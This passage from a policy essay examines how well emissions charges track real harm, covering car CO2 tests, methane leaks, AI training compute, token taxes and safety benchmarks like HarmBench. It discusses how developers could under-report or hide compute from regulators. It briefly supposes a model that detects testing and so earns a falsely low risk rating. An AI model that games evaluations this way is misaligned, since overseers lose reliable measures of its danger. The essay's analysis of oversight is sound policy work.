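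In 2017 the EU began to replace the old test with a more realistic one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported at the time that ICCT's researchers expected the change to cut the gap roughly in half, and that one of them warned of new loopholes that could let it grow again. Cars with old and new official figures were both on sale in 2018, and the gap that year was 33% on the old test and 8% on the new one, according to ICCT. By 2022 it had grown to 14%. Over those four years official figures fell by 7.3%, but emissions on the road fell by only 2.3%. (Díaz and colleagues, who calculate the gap slightly differently, put it at 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023, and still rising.)

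A manufacturer may want a reading that is too high. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, accused carmakers of planning to test the same cars twice during the changeover to a new test. They would aim for low results on the old test, which still decided whether they met their limits, and high results on the new one, which would set the starting point for later cuts. The group calculated that an extra 10 grams on the new test would cancel more than half of the fuel savings the rules were meant to produce by 2025. A refunded charge avoids this particular problem because it compares firms with each other in the same year, not with their own past.

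### Fuel meters in the car

Since 2021, new cars with an engine have had to carry a device that records their fuel use and distance travelled. Garages and inspectors read it during servicing and roadworthiness tests, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. The European Environment Agency says its latest dataset covers about 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024.

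The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave the first results, from 617,194 cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more. The sample leaned towards heavy cars from a few manufacturers, which may have raised the averages. Díaz and colleagues later analysed readings from about 7.8 million cars and weighted them to match sales:

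| Year of registration | Gap for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The new test is much better than the old one for ordinary cars, but the gap between official and on-road emissions still varies by manufacturer, and this variation matters more for a charge than the average does. In the Commission's data, the gap for petrol cars ranged from 10% for one manufacturer to 32% for another. If both sold cars with an official figure of 120 grams, the cars would emit 132 and about 158 grams on the road. A refunded charge based on the official figures would treat the two companies alike, while one based on the fuel readings would move money from the second to the first.

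The Commission's report also shows why rates are awkward to combine. For petrol and diesel cars together, the average gap was 21.2% when every car counted equally and 18.1% when every kilometre did. Either weighting is reasonable, depending on the question. Kilograms from chimneys can be added without choosing a weighting, because a plant that runs for longer emits more of them.

Regulators could not yet base charges on fuel meter readings. Díaz and colleagues' data covered 42% of the relevant cars registered in 2021 and only 13% of those registered in 2023, because garages had seen fewer of the newer cars. Owners can also refuse to share their readings. These gaps matter little for a study, since the official figures of the sampled cars closely match those of the whole fleet. But under a charging scheme, owners of cars that burn a lot of fuel would have a reason to refuse, and the government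 would need something like Sweden's default value for cars without a reading. The meters also have to be accurate, as ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stressed. Manufacturers must demonstrate this when they get a model approved and again in production checks.

Coverage should improve. Under the EU's Euro 7 rules, which apply to new models from 29 November 2026, cars must send their readings wirelessly.

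Europe has in effect tried metering without a charge on the readings, a comparison the Swedish evidence lacks. So far, the gap between official and on-road emissions has been measured but not closed. Díaz and colleagues estimate that among new cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by 1%. This is weak evidence against metering without a charge, though, because the devices arrived only in 2021, manufacturers take years to redesign a car, and drivers already had a fuel gauge and a fuel bill. The EU may eventually attach consequences to the readings, since the law requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could use them to correct each manufacturer's average from 2030.

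### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its official CO2 figure depends on the **utility factor**, the share of the distance that regulators assume people drive on electricity. Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* describes a Transport & Environment analysis in which the assumed share was 84% and the actual share was 27%.

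A car might emit 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. A utility factor of 84% assumes that the engine runs for 16% of the distance, which gives an official figure of 24 grams per kilometre. If the owner actually drives 27% of the distance on electricity, the car emits about 110. The official figure would be wrong even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly, because the error comes from an assumption about how much future owners will drive on electricity.

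Real plug-in hybrids do worse than the car in this example, perhaps because their engines often run even when the battery has charge. Transport & Environment reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams on the road, against 24 in official tests. Conventional cars emitted 169. The group campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but its figures come from the Environment Agency's data and continue the trend that Díaz and colleagues found.

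Between 2023 and 2024, the on-road emissions of new plug-in hybrids rose by 5% while their official emissions fell by 15%. Regulators assume that cars with a longer electric range are driven more on electricity, so a manufacturer can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if the owner rarely charges it.

The utility factor is a kind of default value, but it discourages firms from measuring, while the Swedish default is high enough that firms save money by measuring. The EU assumes that plug-in hybrids drive on electricity far more than they do, so manufacturers would lose if regulators replaced the assumption with readings. The EU tightened the factor in 2025 and planned to tighten it again, and the carmakers' association lobbied to cancel the second step. The Commission proposed on 28 November 2026 to keep the 2025 factors until 2030, Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher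 Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. The delay would apply to cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*, and member states and the European Parliament can still object. From 2030, regulators would update the factors regularly from real driving data.

### Whether a rough figure is good enough

Defenders of feebates can reply that the schemes still shifted purchases towards lower-rated models, even if the ratings were wrong. This is a good reply for ordinary cars. If two petrol cars have official figures of 150 and 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre and both emit 19% more on the road, a buyer who chooses the second saves about 36 grams per kilometre, slightly more than the official difference of 30. A feebate can push people towards cleaner cars as long as the rating errors are similar across the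 cars they choose between.

The reply is much weaker when buyers switch to plug-in hybrids. In the Commission's data for 2021, the average petrol or diesel car had an official figure of 149 grams and emitted 180, while the average plug-in hybrid had an official figure of 40 and emitted 139. Switching from one to the other appeared to save 109 grams but saved only 41. A feebate that paid for each official gram would have paid for about 2.7 times the actual improvement. According to Transport & Environment, the actual saving had shrunk to 24 grams by 2024.

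So evidence that buyers responded to a feebate doesn't prove that it reduced emissions by the amount it paid for. CO2 has a good physical unit, but the official figure was easy to lower without a matching cut in emissions, because manufacturers could prepare for the test and regulators relied on an assumption for the rest.

### The American methane charge

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. It escapes when companies vent it, when equipment leaks and when flares don't burn all of it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to charge large oil and gas facilities for these emissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026) gives the rate as $900 per tonne of methane for 2024, rising to $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026.

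A facility pays only for emissions above an allowance, which depends on how much gas it sells. For a production site, the allowance is 0.2% of the gas it sends to sale. If e is the site's emissions, s is its sales and t is the rate, it pays

**t(e − 0.002s)**

when the result is positive. This closely resembles the refunded charge, with a fixed 0.2% in place of the industry's average emission rate. One difference is that a clean site gets no money back, although its owner can set its unused allowance against the excess at another of the owner's sites.

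The act takes the formula's figure for e from the reports that facilities already file with the EPA. *Waste Emissions Charge for Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, notes that facilities must follow the EPA's reporting methods to calculate what they owe. For some equipment, those methods use an **emission factor**, a standard amount of methane for each device of a given type. A company with 100 such devices multiplies the factor by 100.

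Because of the allowance, an error in e causes a proportionally larger error in the bill. Suppose a site has an allowance of 2,000 tonnes and reports emitting 3,000. At $1,500 per tonne, it owes $1.5 million. If it really emitted 9,000 tonnes, three times what it reported, it should have owed $10.5 million, seven times what it was billed.

The charge would also have covered only a small part of the industry's emissions. The EPA estimated in 2024 that 364 of 2,112 reporting facilities would have to pay, on emissions equivalent to about 20 million tonnes of CO2. According to the agency's national inventory, the same types of facility emitted the equivalent of 188 million tonnes in 2022. Much of the difference comes from deliberate choices, such as the allowances and the exclusion of smaller facilities.

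No facility has to pay the methane charge for emissions before 2034. In March 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution striking down the EPA's rule for collecting the charge. The charge survived, but in July another law moved its start from 2024 to 2034. The EPA can't issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation, so it is unclear how it would collect the money. In September 2025 the agency proposed suspending emissions reporting by oil and gas companies until 2034. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in April 2026 that the charge could not take effect during such a suspension.

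The American case provides evidence about the estimates, but not about how companies would have responded to the price, because nobody has paid it.

### Leaks that an average misses

Sherwin, Rutherford, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, compared the official estimates with measurements taken from the air. They combined 15 aerial campaigns over six regions, which produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas, and used simulations based on field data to estimate all of each region's emissions, from small leaks to very large ones. The industry was losing an average of 2.95% of the gas it produced, according to the New England News Collaborative (2024), compared with the EPA's estimate of 1.01%.

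Axios' *Methane emissions are triple government estimates* (2024) reports that between 0.05% and 1.66% of well sites, depending on the region, emitted most of the methane from well sites. One scientist outside the study told the Associated Press (2024) that most official accounting ignores these super-emitters.

Even when nobody cheats, an average can easily miss the few sites that leak the most. Imagine 1,000 sites, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram an hour and 10 leak 200. Together they leak 2,990 kilograms an hour, and two-thirds of it comes from the ten. To set an emission factor, researchers measure 50 sites at random. There is about a 60% chance that they pick none of the ten, conclude that the average site leaks 1 kilogram an hour and estimate the total at 1,000 kilograms an hour, a third of the true amount. If they pick one of the ten, they get a factor of about 5 and overstate the total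 by two-thirds.

A much larger sample would correct the estimate of total emissions, but each site would still be charged for the average. With a correct factor of 2.99, each of the 1,000 sites would pay for 2.99 kilograms an hour. A site leaking 200 kilograms an hour would pay as much as its neighbours, and repairing the leak would not lower its bill. A company charged this way can lower its bill only by changing the number or type of its devices, so the charge gives it no reason to find the largest leaks.

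Multiplying every company's report by three wouldn't work either, because it would overcharge companies in the cleaner regions. The threefold difference is between the aerial estimates and the EPA's national inventory, and individual companies' reports may be off by more or less than that. The difference also varies by place. Technology Networks reports that in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, the researchers' estimates matched the EPA's or were lower. Measurements by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, put national emissions at over four times the EPA's estimate, but losses ranged from under 1% of production in some oil and gas basins to nearly 8% in others.

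Aerial surveys work better for measuring a region's methane than for billing a company, because large leaks come and go. Suppose a site leaks 200 kilograms an hour for 5% of the time, so it averages 10 kilograms an hour. An aircraft that passes once has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing the leak, and a bill based on that flight would be zero or 20 times the right amount. For a company with 1,000 such sites, leaking independently of each other, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would usually be within about 30% of the right figure. A company with ten sites would have a 60% chance of paying nothing.

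More flights would narrow the range, and instruments kept on site would narrow it further, at a cost. For a small company, a regulator might do better to require prompt repairs than to charge for emissions. The EPA's Super Emitter Program targets the largest leaks, but the agency has paused it until January 2027, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

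## Compute used to train and run AI models

Compute is the calculation that chips perform to train or run an AI model. It looks more like a smokestack reading than any other AI quantity a government might charge for. Christoph argues in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators could verify compute independently, much as they measure carbon emissions, because companies already meter, log and bill for it. But methane can also be measured in physical units, and the American charge on it still relied partly on averages. A compute charge would also depend on who measures the compute and whether more compute means more danger.

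### Counting operations

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. They estimate the total in one of two ways.

The first starts from the model. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token it reads, it performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore about

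**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Faivre and Cen say it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Austria's regulator puts the figure at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

The second method starts from the hardware. A developer multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that peak they achieved (U):

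**C = N × L × H × U**

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed, 16,000 of them would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 55 days, enough to train Llama 3.

Both formulas appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer successfully contests this. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and has to assess and reduce the model's risks. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They divide up a developer's compute like this:

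| Counts towards the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic training data, even the samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can get |
| Training any existing weights (parameters) that the developer builds into the model | Training a "parent" model in order to distil it, which means teaching a new model to imitate it |
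| | Research whose only product is what the staff learned |

The developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30%. At a charge of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a developer that reported 4 × 10^25 FLOP would pay $40 million before any refund, although the correct amount could be anywhere from $28 million to $52 million. This margin is not much worse than the one in Sweden, where a boiler could emit 26% more than was reported and still pass. But an independent laboratory checks the Swedish instrument every year, while the developer judges the accuracy of its own method.

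### One number, with some double counting

Compute easily meets the first condition because it has a true zero, and 4 × 10^25 FLOP is twice as much as 2 × 10^25. Chips can calculate with more or fewer digits of precision, so the count depends on a small convention. The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, and applying that rule doesn't require a panel of experts.

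Operations can also be summed across chips, months and companies, but summing the EU's figures for models can count the same operations more than once. Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the weights, and two others each build on those weights with another 2 × 10^25. Under the rule on existing weights, the later models' figures include the original training, so the three figures would be 3, 5 and 5 × 10^25. They total 13 × 10^25, although the chips performed only 7 × 10^25 operations. This isn't a problem when estimating how capable each model might be, but a charge based on these figures would bill for the first company's training three times.

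The EU's rule for deciding who is responsible for a modified model counts each company's compute separately. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its legal provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If ten companies each modified the same model using 30% of the original training compute, they would use three times that compute in total, but generally none would become a provider.

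The agency could avoid both problems by charging each company once for every operation it runs, regardless of which model the operation belongs to. It would still have to decide which operations to include. The Commission uses two definitions of "training compute". For ordinary models, it counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, but for models that may pose a systemic risk, it also counts work such as generating private synthetic data. The agency would have to choose one definition, and developers would fight over it, because each exclusion would save money for those who do most of the excluded work.

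### Who reads the meter

Compute should be easy to meter continuously because the equipment it runs on keeps constant records, but companies hold those records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

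Cloud companies' billing records are the best check on compute use available now. They show which chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari classes them as ready for regulators to use. They have an advantage over a boiler operator's own instrument, because the cloud company has no reason to record fewer chip-hours than it can bill for. This advantage disappears when a developer owns its data centres, or when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. Records from one cloud company also don't show what a customer ran at another.

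Even a complete record of chip-hours leaves out U, the share of peak speed the chips achieved. If the developer with 16,000 chips claimed a U of 35% instead of 50%, its measured compute would drop by 30% with no change in the training. A regulator could follow Sweden's approach and assume 100% unless the developer can prove a lower figure. That default would double this developer's bill, so good logs would be well worth the cost of keeping them.

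The regulator would also need to know what the chips were used for. Faivre and Cen point out that utility companies already meter data centres' electricity, but that it is much harder to tell which part was used for AI. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports accuracy of 95% across ten types of model. But those tests used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a company that disguises its training.

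A counter inside the chip would be the closest thing to a sealed meter. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering still needs research and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

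A company could also hide some of its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch located the facilities that house 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size running at half speed would pass the EU's threshold in about 23 days, so a site at the limit of detection could still train a model that the law treats as a systemic risk.

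Koopmanschap and Barten discuss countries that break a treaty. A company that sells AI to the public has a harder time hiding, because its customers can see that it has a model and an auditor can ask what the model was trained on. Such a company would more likely under-report its compute or move some of it to a country without the charge.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough if outside auditors do the checking, as accredited laboratories do in Sweden, but auditors would need a standard method for checking compute, which they don't currently have.

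### A filter is easier than a price

Whether training compute measures the right thing is a bigger problem than how to meter it. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as the usual mark of a general-purpose model, but in its own examples, a chess program, a weather model or a speech transcription system could use ten times as much without being general-purpose.

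The Commission uses compute as a filter, so it can make exceptions. It can exclude a chess program that exceeds the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities warrant it. A charge has less room for exceptions because compute determines the amount owed. Unless officials exempted them, weather forecasters would pay the same rate per operation as the developer of a model that can plan cyberattacks.

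Among general-purpose models built with similar methods, more compute tends to produce a more capable model, which is the best argument for charging on compute. But methods change quickly, and a developer with a more efficient method pays less for an equally dangerous model. Suppose two developers with equal output build equally dangerous models, one using 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the other, with a more efficient method, using 2 × 10^25. At $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, they pay in $40 million and $20 million. Because their output is equal, each gets $30 million back, which leaves the efficient developer $10 million ahead. If every developer became more efficient at the same pace, only the size of the payments would change, but one developer usually gets a new method before the others.

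A more capable model sometimes takes less compute to train than a less capable one from the same company. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. If so, a charge on training compute would have been lower for GPT-5, as though it were the safer model.

Fixed thresholds also have trouble keeping up with growth in compute. Ansari notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Ansari says that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising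 the threshold to 10^26 operations. A charge per operation needs no threshold, so it would avoid this problem.

### Compute after training

A model also uses compute every time someone runs it (inference). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the hardware review, finds that inference compute is not counted by the EU's threshold, the American reporting order that President Trump's administration revoked in 2025 or the UK's emerging code. Yet a developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. A charge proportional to training compute alone would be 99% lower for the second model.

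Running a popular model can take more compute than training it. Processing a token takes about six operations per parameter in training, but only about two when the model is in use, whether it is reading the token or producing it. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need to process 45 trillion in use to match its training compute, which would take 45 days at a trillion tokens a day.

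Charging for both kinds of compute would close this gap, but if the refund were shared out by tokens, developers of large models would end up paying developers of small ones, whatever the models did for users. A firm's net payment for running compute would depend on its operations per token, which depend mainly on how many parameters its model has. This might save electricity, but the developer of a small model would earn a net refund even if the model had no safeguards.

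The charge could penalize safeguards. If a developer uses another 10^24 FLOP to train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, that training counts because it updates the model's parameters, and it adds $1 million to the charge before the refund. Using a second model to screen conversations for misuse adds running compute to each conversation. The EU's rules exclude compute used for testing, and a charge could do the same. Exempting safety training would be much harder, because the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful, and developers would have a reason to label as much training as possible "safety".

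### The first developer and the tenth

Even if every developer needed the same compute for the same capability, the harm might not add up the way the compute does. This objection came up in 2023, in response to a tax that Sammet and Wale proposed for an AI governance hackathon to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. The tax is the number of parameters in a model multiplied by the bytes of data used to train it and by a rate for the type of data. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, this is close to a compute tax. In their example, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion, which they put at 200 times the cost of training it.

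Sammet and Wale chose a linear formula, partly so that a developer can't save money by feeding in the data a little at a time. They also thought it would be more robust to surprises. If someone found a way to build AGI with half the parameters, a $1 trillion fee would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. Under a steeply curved formula, it might fall by a factor of a million.

James Lester replied in a comment that the comparison with a carbon tax fails. A thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense for them to pay a thousand times as much. But the first company to train a new generation of model advances the whole field, and companies that later train similar models add less risk. Once a stronger model is available, he argued, charging $1 billion to train a weaker one makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe.

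Suppose ten developers each use the same amount of compute on similar models. The first adds 50 units of risk and the other nine add 2 each, for a total of 68. Under a charge per operation set to cover the total, each developer would pay for 6.8 units. The first would pay about a seventh of what it should, and the others more than three times what they should. If the charge were refunded and all ten had equal output, they would all break even.

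Lester suggested measuring each model against the leading one instead. In his rough illustration, a developer would pay only if its model had at least 30% as many parameters as the leader's, and the charge would be proportional to the excess. If the leading model had a trillion parameters, the developer of a model with 500 billion would pay on 200 billion of them. If the leader then doubled in size, the threshold would rise to 600 billion and the developer of a new model with 500 billion would pay nothing. This tracks the risk of racing ahead better than a flat rate does, but the base is no longer additive, since the charge for a training run would depend on what rivals had built. It would also reward developers for letting someone else go first, which a government may want.

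He also doubted that a tax was the right tool. He guessed that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning a race to AGI, and thought requiring formal permission for the most powerful models would be easier than taxing them. He acknowledged that his argument depends on the intuition that a model's danger comes mainly from its size relative to the leader's, and that he might change his mind.

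That intuition fits racing better than misuse. Suppose ten companies each have 10 million users, and one user in a million commits a serious crime with the model's help. If the tenth company's users are new, it adds ten crimes, as many as the first. If its users have only switched from other companies, it adds none unless its safeguards are weaker. With weaker safeguards, it may attract criminals from all the other companies and could add more crimes than any of them, even though it came last and used the least compute.

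The risks of accidents inside the companies can also be added fairly accurately while they are small. If each of ten developers independently has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, close to the sum of 10%. If each has a 20% chance, the true chance is 89%, but the sum is 200%, which is meaningless as a probability. A charge could be based on the sum of small risks like these, but a developer's share of the risk depends on its precautions as well as its compute.

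Lester's objection rules out a flat charge aimed at the risk of pushing the field forward, but not every additive charge. For misuse, the better base would be the amount of use multiplied by a measured rate of harm, and training compute measures neither.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes a permit system to correct for the difference between compute and danger. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits for it. The number of permits a developer needs would depend on its compute and on a risk multiplier informed by independent evaluations. Developers that showed stronger safeguards and lower misuse risk would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules.

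The multiplier can reduce the number of permits a developer needs even when a safeguard adds compute. Suppose one permit covers 10^24 FLOP at a multiplier of 1, and a developer trains a model with 40 × 10^24 FLOP at a multiplier of 2. It needs 80 permits. If it adds another 10^24 FLOP for safety training and the evaluators lower its multiplier to 1.5, it needs 41 × 1.5, or 61.5. At $1 million per permit, it saves $18.5 million on permits.

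But the bill is now only as accurate as the evaluation. Suppose a developer whose multiplier should be 2 gets 1.5, perhaps because its model can detect when it is being tested. Its 40 units of compute then need 60 permits instead of 80, so a 25% error in the multiplier cuts the bill by 25%, however precisely the regulator has measured the compute. The error also weakens the cap, because the 20 permits the developer no longer needs would cover another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the mistaken multiplier, enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold.

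In a refunded charge, the same error can do more damage. Take two developers with equal output and 40 units of compute each, at $1 million per weighted unit:

| Multipliers | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (correct) | receives $20 million | pays $20 million |
| 1 and 1.5 | receives $10 million | pays $10 million |
| 1 and 1 | breaks even | breaks even |

An error of 25% halves the net payment, and one of 50% removes it altogether.

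The multiplier also has to be more than a ranking, because a multiplier of 2 implies that each operation is twice as dangerous as one with a multiplier of 1. Weighting compute by risk therefore brings back the measurement problem that compute was supposed to avoid. Christoph acknowledges some of the limits, writing that "compute is not harm". He expects trouble with defining high-stakes runs and with developers who split up their work to stay below the threshold.

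Christoph compares his permit plan to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and concludes that pricing risk imperfectly is better than not pricing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of partly measured work shows that this conclusion is too general. The permits would probably do some good if the evaluations roughly tracked danger, but the case for them depends far more on the evaluations than on compute being easy to count.

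### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues would tax the tokens that chips generate instead. They want to limit the economic damage from AI, such as lost jobs and shrinking tax revenue, so their tax doesn't need to track how dangerous a model is. In their example, a developer that bills a customer $1 for tokens pays 10 cents to the government. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

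One argument for taxing tokens rather than FLOP is that compute is an unstable measure of what a model produces. If a developer halves the operations needed to write the same 1,000 tokens of code, a FLOP tax falls by half, although the code replaces just as much human work. The argument also applies to safety, because instructions for building a weapon are no less dangerous when the model writes them with fewer operations. But a token tax would charge the same for those instructions as for a cake recipe of the same length and price, and it would collect nothing from a developer that gives its model away.

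Token counts are hard to verify. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the software that splits the text, and a developer can under-report by choosing among several valid ways of splitting it. Many models also generate reasoning before they answer, which an outside auditor can't see. If a developer fails an audit, Irwin and colleagues would charge it for the typical use of that type of model. Sweden's default works because it is high. With a default set at the average, a developer whose customers use more than that would pay less by failing the audit than by passing it.

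Nobody has yet worked out how to set those typical rates, so for now an auditor would need access to the system's inner workings. The tax would also miss a company that runs an open model on its own chips, because that company buys no tokens. To find such companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. A compute charge would need both as well.

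## Scores on AI safety benchmarks

In a safety benchmark, testers send a model a fixed set of prompts, and a grader scores the answers. This measures some of the model's outputs, so it gets closer to harmful behaviour than compute, which counts the operations that go into the model. Benchmarks already produce a number for each model, and a regulator could charge developers for every percentage point of failures.

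### From prompts to a score

HarmBench consists of 400 prompts with harmful requests. About half of the requests are direct, a quarter are set inside a longer scenario, and a quarter are for copyrighted text. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, harassment and misinformation.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs HarmBench as one of five tests on a public leaderboard. CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), which introduced the leaderboard, noted that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018 but evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

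Two language models, one made by OpenAI and one by Meta, grade each HarmBench answer on a five-point scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the two grades are averaged. The tested model's HarmBench score is the average over all the prompts. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, that average would be the **refusal rate**, the share of harmful requests that the model turned down.

The other four tests work similarly. SimpleSafetyTests contains blunt requests about severe harms, and AnthropicRedTeam uses prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse too much. BBQ tests for social stereotypes with multiple-choice questions. The overall HELM Safety score is the plain average of the five.

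The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models as of November 2025. Averaging the four tests other than HarmBench shows where the differences come from:

| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
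| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Almost every model passes almost every test except HarmBench. Researchers describe the other tests as saturated, because they no longer distinguish between models. Saturated tests still affect the charge. Grok-4's shortfall from a perfect score is 30 times GPT-5's on HarmBench alone (0.60 against 0.02), but only about nine times GPT-5's on the overall score. Adding four easy tests to HarmBench would therefore cut the ratio between the two developers' charges by more than two-thirds, without any change in either model.

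Scores also depend on the graders, and researchers often don't report how consistent they are. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 did not report agreement between graders corrected for chance. The correction matters when most answers pass, because two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree on about 90% of them. Caban chose the papers by hand, so the share may be different in the field as a whole. Using the scores for billing would also create a conflict of interest, since OpenAI and Meta would have built the instruments that measure their own models and their competitors'.

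### Choosing the weights

The HELM average weights tests equally, so each prompt in a shorter test has more influence on the score. Stanford AIMS's benchmark catalogue entries, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*, list 100 prompts for the first test and 995 for the second. One SimpleSafetyTests prompt therefore counts about ten times as much as one AnthropicRedTeam prompt.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 direct requests and 400 disguised ones. Model A refuses 90% of the direct requests and 60% of the disguised ones, while model B refuses 70% and 76%. Their developers have equal output and pay $1 million for each percentage point of failures, with the money refunded by output:

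| Weighting | A's score | B's score | A's developer | B's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test counts equally | 75% | 73% | receives $1 million | pays $1 million |
| Each prompt counts equally | 66% | 74.8% | pays $4.4 million | receives $4.4 million |

Both weightings are reasonable, and the models gave the same answers under both. The ranking by real scores can also depend on the weighting. Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead of Llama 4 Maverick on the average of all five tests, but Llama is ahead if only HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests count. No physical constant, like the molecular masses used for nitrogen oxides, determines how many stereotyped answers equal one set of instructions for making a poison.

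### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

A regulator could avoid some of this by basing the charge on HarmBench scores alone. This would make sense if HarmBench measured a single trait, such as a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, with methods psychologists use to check exams. They used HELM's results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts and counted an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it full marks.

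They first tested whether one number per model could explain which prompts it passed. They used a statistical model that gives each prompt a difficulty and each AI model an ability to refuse, and predicts the chance of a pass from the two. They fitted it to 80% of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They then repeated the test with three abilities per model, one each for direct requests, requests inside a scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

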